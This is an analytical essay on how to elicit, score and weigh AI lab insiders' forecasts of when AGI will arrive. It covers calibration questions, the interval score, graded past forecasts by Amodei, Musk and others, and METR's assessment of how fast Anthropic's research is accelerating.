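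An insider's answers to the test questions can show how much to widen their AGI interval. If 12 of their 20 test intervals contain the answer when the stated confidence is 80%, normally distributed errors would imply making the AGI interval about 1.5 times as wide. Ten questions are too few for a reliable estimate. With a pass mark of seven, an expert whose 80% intervals contain the answer only half the time has a 17% chance of passing, and a calibrated expert has a 12% chance of failing. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 14, those chances fall to 6% and 9%. These figures assume that the questions are independent, which 20 questions about next year's benchmark scores would not be.

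Good test questions about AI are easy to find. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to forecast the longest software task, measured by how long a person would need, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was then an hour and a half. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and three hours among the public. On May 8, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes, which was already above the public's median with more than seven months left in the year.

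A forecaster should ask about several kinds of outcome. Participants in a survey of predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks is only weak evidence for that date, because predicting scores didn't test whether they understand what separates high scores from AGI.

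### "When?" and "How likely by then?"

The form of the question can also change the date itself. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the researchers said how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance at fixed times, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The first group's answers put a 50% chance at 17 years, or about 2040, while the second group's put it at 34 years, or about 2057.

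AI has advanced so much since then that the dates are outdated, but asking about fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues found an even larger gap, which they could not explain, between two descriptions of what sounds like nearly the same event. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for machines outperforming people at all tasks, and in 2116 for machines being able to fully automate all occupations.

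One possible reason for the fixed-year effect is that people take the listed years as a hint about what is reasonable. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may hesitate to give a 90% chance of AGI within 10. If so, listing 2027, 2028 and 2029 could push the answers toward earlier dates. Nobody appears to have tested this on insiders who expect AGI within a few years.

Interviewers nearly always ask "when?", the form of question that produced earlier dates in the surveys. Hassabis's answers at Davos showed the opposite pattern. His range of dates began later than the year by which he gave AGI a 50% chance, though the moderator had supplied that year and he only had to agree. A questioner should ask in both forms, let the insider supply the numbers, and point out any contradiction to them.

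### A questionnaire for a lab insider

The Forecasting Research Institute first asks people for the chance of AGI before 2100 and then, supposing it happens, for the year. The questionnaire below does the same with a 20-year limit, which leaves room for AGI that comes very late or never. The last column shows how much of each step a forecaster can still do with only a public remark.

| Step | Question for the insider | With only a public remark |
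|---|---|---|
| 1. Resolution criteria | What must the system do to count as AGI, who will judge, and does a pause in development void the forecast? | Yes, from the speaker's earlier statements, with every addition marked |
| 2. Not within 20 years | How likely is it that no such system exists by December 2046, for any reason? | Only as the forecaster's own estimate |
| 3. Dates | Suppose it does exist by then. By what date would you be 90% sure it had arrived? By what date would you give it only a 10% chance? Which date has even odds? | No, but the forecaster can compare several readings of the range |
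| 4. Check on the range | How likely is it to arrive between your 10% and 90% dates? If your answer isn't 80%, which date would you move? | No |
| 5. Fixed years | Without the assumption in step 3, how likely is AGI by the end of 2028, 2030 and 2035? | Only if the speaker has given a probability for a year elsewhere |
| 6. Reasons to be wrong | Imagine your 90% date has passed without AGI. What went wrong? Imagine it came before your 10% date. What did you miss? Do you want to change anything? | Partly, from obstacles the speaker has named |
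| 7. Test questions | Give 80% intervals for 20 quantities that we will know within a year. | No, though dated past forecasts can stand in |

The answers to steps 2, 3 and 5 have to be consistent. An insider who puts 10% on "not within 20 years" and gives the end of 2030 as the even-odds date in step 3 implies a 45% chance of AGI by then, because half of the remaining 90% falls before that date. If the same insider answers 25% for 2030 in step 5, the questioner should show both figures and ask which is closer to what the insider believes. Putting 15% on "not within 20 years" is also inconsistent with being 90% sure of AGI by 2032.

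The evidence for the sixth step is mixed. In a 1980 study that Haran and colleagues describe, people became less confident when they had to think of evidence against their answers. Mandel and colleagues cite a study in which people imagined that their first estimate was wrong, thought of reasons and estimated again. The average of their two estimates was more accurate than the average of two estimates made without this exercise. But Hu and Simmons tried several ways to lower people's confidence after they had filled in bins, and each had no effect or backfired. An insider's reasons are useful even if the dates don't change, because a forecaster can learn from them what to watch. If an insider says that AGI would arrive later without a breakthrough in long-term memory, and a year passes without one, the insider should move the date or explain why memory no longer matters.

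The forecaster should avoid test questions about anything the insider's company controls, such as its release dates. Better topics include the longest task METR finds a rival's model can complete, the price of a fixed amount of computing power, and total spending on data centers. Some of the questions should resolve within three months, so the insider can learn from the misses before giving a new AGI interval.

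For Hassabis's October remark, the record card already covers the first step, and his Davos answer helps a little with the fifth. The obstacles he named in January partly cover the sixth. His percentiles are missing, and later analysis can't recover them from "two to three years". His past forecasts can only partly replace the test questions, because he chose which ones to make and seldom attached a probability.

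## Scoring insiders' past forecasts

Few lab leaders will answer twenty test questions, but many have made dated forecasts about AI, and several of those dates have passed. These forecasts are a poor substitute for test questions because speakers choose what to predict, journalists choose what to print, and the speaker's company may hold the only data on what happened. Anyone scoring the forecasts can reduce the effect of those choices by deciding how to collect and judge them before checking the outcomes.

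### Building the record

The forecaster first chooses a fixed set of sources, such as every public interview a chief executive gave in 2025 that has a transcript, and records every dated statement in them, however dull. A forecast the speaker repeats at three conferences counts once. The forecaster then fills in the criteria for each statement, as on the record card for Hassabis's remark, and notes who has the data. This should happen before anyone checks the outcomes, because it is easy to find a reading that suits a known result.

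Transcripts are better than news reports for scoring past forecasts. Fortune reported that Amodei told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. In a transcript posted by Versolexis, he said "we might be 6 to 12 months away" from models doing most or all of that work. A forecaster could reasonably put 80% on the first version and 40% on the second.

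Most existing collections of forecasts don't choose their source in advance. jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, prefers specific, near-term ones and calls the result a convenience sample. Of eleven graded predictions about 2025, eight overestimated progress. jessicata warns that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI soon.

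Selection alone can skew a record of forecasts. Suppose a hundred insiders forecast the date of some milestone, and their errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of two years. If a journalist prints only the ten earliest dates, those ten will be about three and a half years too early on average.

The timing of forecasts adds a second distortion. A forecast of AGI by the end of 2025 could fail as soon as that year ended, but a forecast of AGI in 2040 can't be shown to be too late until AGI arrives. Until then, the only forecasts that can be marked wrong are those that predicted AGI too early. The record therefore needs to include forecasts that are still open. Several of those below come from jessicata's list, and the rest come from Davos and an interview Amodei gave early in 2026.

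| Open forecast | Made | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk: digital superintelligence, "for sure" | 2025 | End of 2026 |
| Amodei: AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work | January 2026 | July 2026 to January 2027 |
| Anthropic: powerful AI by early 2027 | March 2025 | Mid-2027, on Greenblatt's reading |
| Amodei: Nobel-level research in several fields | January 2026 | January 2028 |
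| Shane Legg: 50% chance of AGI | 2025 | 2028 |
| Sam Altman: AGI "probably" within this US presidential term | 2025 | January 2029 |
| Amodei: 90% chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" | Early 2026 | About 2036 |

Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has given AGI a 50% chance by around 2028 since at least 2011. A single 50% forecast is almost impossible to fault. Probabilities are usually penalized with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), which is 0.25 either way for a 50% forecast. Legg's date is more informative than his probability. If AGI arrived in 2029, he would have been off by about a year on a forecast made nearly two decades earlier. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median date of 2061 for machines that outperform people at every task.

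### The interval score

Date intervals need a penalty that takes both width and misses into account. The interval score does this. For an interval that should contain the true value with probability 1 − α,

score = width + (2/α) × miss,

where the miss is the distance from the true value to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the value falls inside. Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each year of miss costs 10 points.

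Suppose two insiders each give an 80% interval for AGI, one of two to three years and the other of two to eight years. If AGI takes two and a half years, the first scores 1 and the second scores 6. If it takes five years, the first has missed by two years and scores 1 + 10 × 2, or 21, while the second still scores 6. If these were the only two possible outcomes, the narrower interval would have the better expected score whenever its chance of being right was above 75%.

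The rule gives speakers a reason to be honest. Moving the upper end of an interval out by one month always adds a month to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 2/α months if AGI arrives later than that. The change therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of a later arrival exceeds α/2, which is 10% for an 80% interval. The same argument applies to the lower end, so speakers get the best expected score by giving the dates by which they think AGI has a 10% and a 90% chance of having arrived.

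If the speaker gave no probability, a grader should try more than one. If "two to three years" was a 50% interval, each year of miss adds only 4 points to the score, and an arrival after five years scores 9. A six-month miss is trivial for a ten-year forecast but large for a three-month one, so a grader comparing the two can measure the width and the miss in doublings of the waiting time. "Two to three years" is then 0.58 doublings wide, and an arrival after five years misses it by 0.74 doublings, for a score of about 8 at 80% confidence.

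### Amodei on AI writing code

The most disputed insider forecast comes from a March 2025 event, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all code. The deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026.

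Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, but for the whole software industry, his forecast was far too early. After the deadline, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the true share would have had to be about four times that estimate for Amodei to be right.

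Greenblatt's assessment for Redwood Research used what he considered a more charitable reading and looked only at Anthropic. He counted lines that staff merged into shared code, leaving out one-off scripts and data that AI generated for training. In October 2025, seven months after the forecast, he estimated that AI wrote around 50% of these lines, and about 90% on a minority of teams. Counting every script that was at all useful would have brought the company's figure closer to 90%. A commenter on jessicata's list doubted that choosing Anthropic was charitable, since companies doing routine programming might rely on AI even more.

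Anthropic later published better data, reporting that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, 14 months after the forecast. Its leaders had publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. So the share of merged code may have passed 90% by then, but Anthropic hadn't shown that it had.

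Amodei's twelve-month forecast was partly right for some individuals. In January 2026, Nolan reported that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months (*Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, 2026). Cherny's experience doesn't show that the forecast was true of the whole company. Amodei also said only that this "may" happen, which committed him to very little.

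In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Dario Amodei*, Amodei says that the 90% forecast came true "at least at some places" and that people mistook it for a claim that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He calls the share of lines AI writes "a very weak criterion," well short of AI completing 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish. He is right that these milestones are very different, but reaching the weaker one late counts more against a forecast than reaching the harder one late would.

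However, Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Someone who expected the share to stay near that level would have been much further off than Amodei, who foresaw the direction and rough scale of the change but got the timing wrong.

Greenblatt estimated that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months on a reasonable definition. At the 12-month midpoint, Amodei's "three to six months" missed by six months. Treated as an 80% interval, his forecast scores 63 months, which is its 3-month width plus 10 times the 6-month miss. An interval of 3 to 18 months would have scored 15. Treated as a 50% interval, his forecast scores 27. Measured in doublings at 80% confidence, it scores 11, worse than a forecast of AGI in two to three years would score if AGI took five.

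Greenblatt also compared the forecast with his own expectations. He read Amodei as giving about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, and thought his own forecast would have scored a little over one bit better, meaning he would have put slightly more than twice as much probability on what actually happened.

### Musk on AI smarter than any one human

In April 2024, Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, guessed that AI "smarter than any one human" would exist "probably around the end of next year," meaning the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*).

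Marcus (2026) says in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk's forecast didn't come true. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, had offered Musk a million-dollar bet against it. jessicata, who has no such stake, called the forecast "mostly false," adding that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) also judged that chatbots had not become smarter than people by the end of 2025. Even if we accept Brockman's September 2026 remark that OpenAI had reached AGI, and count that as Musk's milestone, the forecast was about eight months early.

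Musk has since given later dates. NDTV reported his Davos forecast, Marcus quoted the one from August, and *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026) reported the one from September.

| When he spoke | What AI would do | By when | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | 21 months |
| January 2026 | Be smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 11 to 23 months |
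| August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | 16 months |
| September 2026 | Surpass people in every field | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | 15 months or more |

In the 29 months between April 2024 and August 2026, Musk's predicted date moved 24 months later. The August 2026 forecast covers only digital work, which is probably an easier goal, so the real slippage may be larger. A forecaster who applied the first half of this record to Musk's latest date would expect it to slip too. But a date that keeps slipping can eventually be right, and AI has improved a great deal since 2024.

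### Full working days and research interns

In 2025, Julian Schrittwieser extrapolated the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete and predicted that models would be able to "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" by mid-2026. The podcast *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?* introduces him as a researcher at Anthropic who previously worked on the game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and MuZero at Google DeepMind.

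On METR's usual measure, which requires success only half the time, his forecast came true months early. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in early 2026, and METR found that Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests can measure.

An employer would not say that someone who fails half their assignments can work a full day alone. METR estimated that Mythos had an 80% success rate on tasks that take people only about three hours. The reliability most jobs need is also hard to test, according to METR (2026), because measuring a 99% success rate would take roughly 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. METR's tasks are also self-contained, while most long projects involve working with other people.

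Schrittwieser's wording could refer to either the 50% or the 80% success rate. If he was 80% sure of his forecast, his Brier score is 0.04 using the 50% success rate and 0.64 using the 80% success rate. A grader who hadn't chosen the success rate beforehand could report either score.

OpenAI's goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026 has a similar problem. In *Research acceleration*, a post from that month, OpenAI said it had met the goal, which would make it one of the few insider targets achieved on time. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reported that in October OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code that serves models to users.

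Whether that amounts to an intern is subjective. Interns also need help with many of their tasks, though most would expect to finish more than a quarter of any major kind of assignment. OpenAI set the goal, judged the result, and could direct its own staff toward meeting the goal. A forecaster should record the goal as met according to OpenAI, but give it less weight than a forecast that someone else judged.

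### Mathematics came sooner than expected

Insiders have also been too cautious. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao explained the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. Only a year or so earlier, OpenAI had forecast that AI would start making significant discoveries about two years later than it did.

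Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year, which now looks about right. Aidan McLau made a bolder forecast, giving a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million award, in 2025. jessicata marked the forecast false, and its Brier score of 0.36 is worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have received. A skeptic who gave the same event a 1% chance would have a near-perfect score, whether they thought it was two years away or fifty. Asking for a date as well as a probability would distinguish between those skeptics.

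AI researchers as a group were much less accurate. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares two surveys that asked when AI would prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. The median answer was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. AI reached that level by 2026, forty years ahead of the first date and eleven ahead of the second.

None of this settles when AGI will arrive by Hassabis's definition, which requires a system that could invent a conjecture as deep as the Riemann hypothesis. He says proving existing conjectures isn't enough.

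### How outsiders did

The *AI 2027* scenario is unusual in having many numerical predictions that its own writers later graded. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that progress across the quantities checked ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised this to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. At 65%, a development that the scenario placed 12 months ahead takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16.

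Accuracy varied widely across the components. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The length of coding tasks AI could complete grew at 104% of the pace in the group's intended forecast, or 66% of the pace in an erroneous graph it had published.

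The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions before averaging. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered those figures less informative. The choice of method affects the result as much as the July revision did. The 65% figure also overstates how far off the writers' actual beliefs were, because their median dates were later than the scenario's.

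Other outsiders erred in the opposite direction by expecting slower progress, though AI experts were less wrong than superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and it later checked their answers in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%.

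The tournament's longer-range forecasts are still open. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports forecast dates for an AI that could pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, handle programming interviews and learn a hard video game quickly. Superforecasters gave a median of 2060 and a 90% interval of 2035 to 2120. All experts together gave a median of 2046 and an interval of 2029 to 2097. The score for a 90% interval is its width in years plus a penalty of 20 points for each year it misses by. If the system appeared in 2029, the superforecasters would score 85 + 20 × 6, or 205, and the experts 68. An insider who had said "2025 to 2027" in 2022 would also have missed but would score only 42, because a wide interval can do badly too if it starts too late.

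Alexander found that nine of the 32 milestones in the 2022 survey of AI researchers had arrived early by 2023, eight of them outside the researchers' 90% intervals. None had arrived late, but none could have, because the earliest median date for any milestone still outstanding was 2024. The eight early arrivals outside the intervals are better evidence that the forecasts were too late than the absence of late arrivals is. Even if each milestone had a 10% chance of coming that early, only about three of the 32 should have done so. The count still exaggerates how many separate errors the researchers made, since ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the nine milestones and AI had reached some of the others before the survey began.

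Alexander also found that the typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, a slip of six months per year. Musk's dates slipped similarly, by about ten months per year. The researchers seem to have answered partly with a number of years that sounded reasonable whenever they were asked.

Greenblatt's extrapolation of METR's trend for Redwood Research was too slow, as the tournament's forecasts were. He expected a time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, and three hours at 80% success, but Mythos had reached both by June. A month before making this extrapolation, he had correctly doubted Amodei's forecast about code, so a skeptic can be right about one insider's deadline and still underestimate the underlying trend.

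### Direction, size and horizon of the errors

Insiders' short-term forecasts about coding and general intelligence were mostly too early, while OpenAI's forecast about discoveries was too late. Forecasts by outsiders in the tournament and the surveys were mostly too late. By Greenblatt's estimate, Amodei's prediction about code took two to three times as long to come true as he expected, though the delay was under a year. The surveyed researchers' forecasts about mathematics were off by decades.

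How much this counts against insiders depends heavily on how strictly one grades them. Four of their forecasts have clear deadlines and are now due:

| Forecast | Strict grading | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: smarter than any one human by end of 2025 | Missed | Missed |
| Amodei: 90% of code by September 2025 | Missed | Met, on some teams |
| Schrittwieser: full working days by mid-2026 | Missed, at 80% success | Met, at 50% success |
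| OpenAI: research intern by September 2026 | Undecided, with no outside test | Met |

Suppose each speaker was 80% sure. We can compare the hypothesis that insiders are calibrated, so 80% of such forecasts come true, with the hypothesis that they are overprecise and only 45% do. A miss is 2.75 times as likely if they are overprecise, and a hit is 1.8 times as likely if they are calibrated. Under strict grading, the three misses favor overprecision by about 21 to 1. Under lenient grading, one miss and three hits favor calibration by about 2 to 1, so the conclusion depends mainly on how the forecasts are graded.

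Those odds also require the outcomes to be independent, but they aren't, because three of the four forecasts depended largely on how quickly AI agents improved at programming. If that one development decided whether Amodei and Schrittwieser were right, their two misses count as one, and the strict odds drop from 21:1 to about 8:1. The forecasts also come from different people, so each person's record is even smaller, and Musk's misses shouldn't count against Hassabis.

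These four forecasts also had short horizons. The longest, Musk's, looked 21 months ahead, and none was an interval of several years for AGI. Amodei gave a rough guide to errors over longer horizons when he looked back on the three years since his previous interview with Patel. He said progress had gone about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there." An error of that size is at least as large as the width of Hassabis's October interval, though the estimate is Amodei's own and made from memory.

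Most of the resolved forecasts also concern work that is easy to check, such as code that runs or a proof that holds. Amodei told Patel that he was very confident about such tasks. His remaining doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR or writing a novel. Hassabis's definition of AGI also depends on doing hard-to-verify work, because nobody can quickly check whether a new scientific hypothesis is important.

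## Judging private knowledge, motives and selection

A speaker's record shows how often past forecasts came true, but not why the latest one changed. Hassabis may have shortened his range in October 2026 because he had seen something at Google that outsiders won't see until next year. He may also have wanted governments to hurry. A forecaster outside the lab can't observe his evidence or his motives, but can work out which questions private evidence can settle and whether a speaker's interests favor shorter or longer dates.

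### What insiders see first

Staff at a frontier lab use new models before the public does, see training results as they come in, and notice how quickly their colleagues do research. To estimate a date for AGI from this, they need to know how fast progress is and how much more is needed. They have much better private evidence about the speed of progress than about how much more is needed.

Scores for unreleased models can settle questions that public models leave open. Before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Todd reviewed the public evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and thought it was too early to tell. Anthropic's Mythos model looked like a jump, but it was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might have produced it. METR later obtained scores for models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating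 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that the public models alone were consistent with one step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but the internal models were inconsistent with that pattern.

This head start is much shorter than the period the forecasts cover. If staff get a model six months before its release, they know roughly what a well-informed outsider will know six months later. Six months of news can change a forecast a lot, but it seldom lets anyone place an event two or three years away within a twelve-month window.

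Even lab insiders have trouble judging how far away AGI is. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's tests of public models in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models kept improving quickly on some tasks but were weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Lab employees may have better models, but they have not shown that they can measure how close a model is to being able to invent an important hypothesis, an ability that Hassabis's definition of AGI requires.

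### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest look outsiders have had at a lab's private evidence about how fast it is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the assessment.

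The evidence that readers can check comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR weighed this together with evidence it could not publish and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team was not unanimous.

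That range greatly affects the dates. The table shows how long AGI would take at a steady pace for different amounts of remaining progress, measured in years at Anthropic's old pace.

| Current speed | 4 years of old-pace progress left | 6 years left | 10 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times the old pace | 3.1 years | 4.6 years | 7.7 years |
| 2 times | 2.0 years | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 3 times | 1.3 years | 2.0 years | 3.3 years |

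Even someone who knew that exactly six years of progress at the old pace remained would have to allow for anything from 2 to 4.6 years. That range is more than twice as wide as Hassabis's October interval, and it doesn't include any uncertainty about how much progress remains.

But the pace may keep rising if AI keeps making research faster. Suppose it starts at twice the old pace and doubles every year. Work that would have taken four years at the old pace would then take 1.3 years, and ten years of work would take 2.2, so people who disagree widely about how much work remains would give dates less than a year apart. If the pace doubled every two years instead, the same amounts of work would take 1.5 and 2.9 years. This is the strongest argument for a narrow interval, because an insider with good evidence that acceleration compounds could honestly give a one-year window without knowing very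 precisely how much work remains.

### How the estimate moved outside forecasters

METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October. Lifland and colleagues based their 1.7-fold acceleration on that guess, and the figure is close to 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They then kept only the simulated futures from their existing forecasting model that matched the new figure. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the acceleration to have been only 1.2-fold in May, because that implies slower growth between May and November than in most of the remaining futures.

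They also tried simpler methods. Extrapolating the recent pace in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. The full set of dates spans about sixteen months. All of the dates depend largely on data from one company, and the milestone they predict is in AI research, so it is easier to connect to research speed than Hassabis's AGI is. Forecasters who work carefully from the new evidence therefore still disagree by more than the width of Hassabis's window.

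Mowshowitz, who thought the labs had been saying as much for months, barely changed his views. Six weeks before METR's report, the documentation for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model had put the speedup at 1.5 or more. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. If METR is right, discounting the insiders' word made people less accurate. But the insiders were describing how fast their own research was going that month, and being able to observe that gives them no special insight into 2029.

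### What readers cannot check

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, saying the details could help other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra says it also includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI causes most of the current speedup. Readers therefore can't judge whether the acceleration is likely to compound, which is what a narrow interval depends on most.

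Full access might not settle the matter either. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. The people with the best view of a lab's current speed are openly uncertain about it, so an insider who gives a one-year window for AGI needs some further reason for such precision.

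METR also disclosed weaknesses in its own position. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

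None of this evidence comes from Google. Hassabis might have seen something similar there, although his lab rated Gemini 4 Argon below its own thresholds for such acceleration. He told Axios in May that he saw "soft self-improvement," with coding agents making engineers much more productive, but that systems were not yet improving on their own.

### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI has published more of its figures, but they are harder to connect to a date for AGI. According to *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026), by mid-August the company's agents together put in 3.1 days of work for each day a researcher worked. This ratio measures only how long the agents worked, and in October they still completed fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

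The November data on pretraining loss attracted more attention. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

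OpenAI's staff could watch this happen for most of a year before outsiders knew about it, but it is less clear whether it should have changed their AGI dates. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the average over all four years is a better guide to the future than the recent rate. That average is roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate, compared with seven times for the recent rate.

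Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mostly through later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but is unaffected by reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. An OpenAI employee who relied on loss would have been too pessimistic in 2024 and might be too optimistic now.

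Broader measures have not confirmed the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of model capability stayed on trend when OpenAI's loss did not. METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that models differ in how well they use additional output. Until someone explains the discrepancy, honest insiders could look at the same models and predict quite different dates for AGI.

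### Reasons to name an early date, or a late one

An early date can help a company raise money and recruit people who want to be there when AGI arrives. It can also create urgency, which Hassabis gave as his reason for some of his provocative wording in May. He did not say he had adjusted his dates, but a nearer date would serve the same purpose for a speaker who chooses words to make governments act. The financial motive is probably weaker for him than for the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, because Alphabet can fund his lab from its other businesses.

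Companies can also gain from sounding slower than they are, because talk of rapid progress invites regulation and alarms the public. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 allows a rare comparison of public and private wording. In public, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the speedup exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

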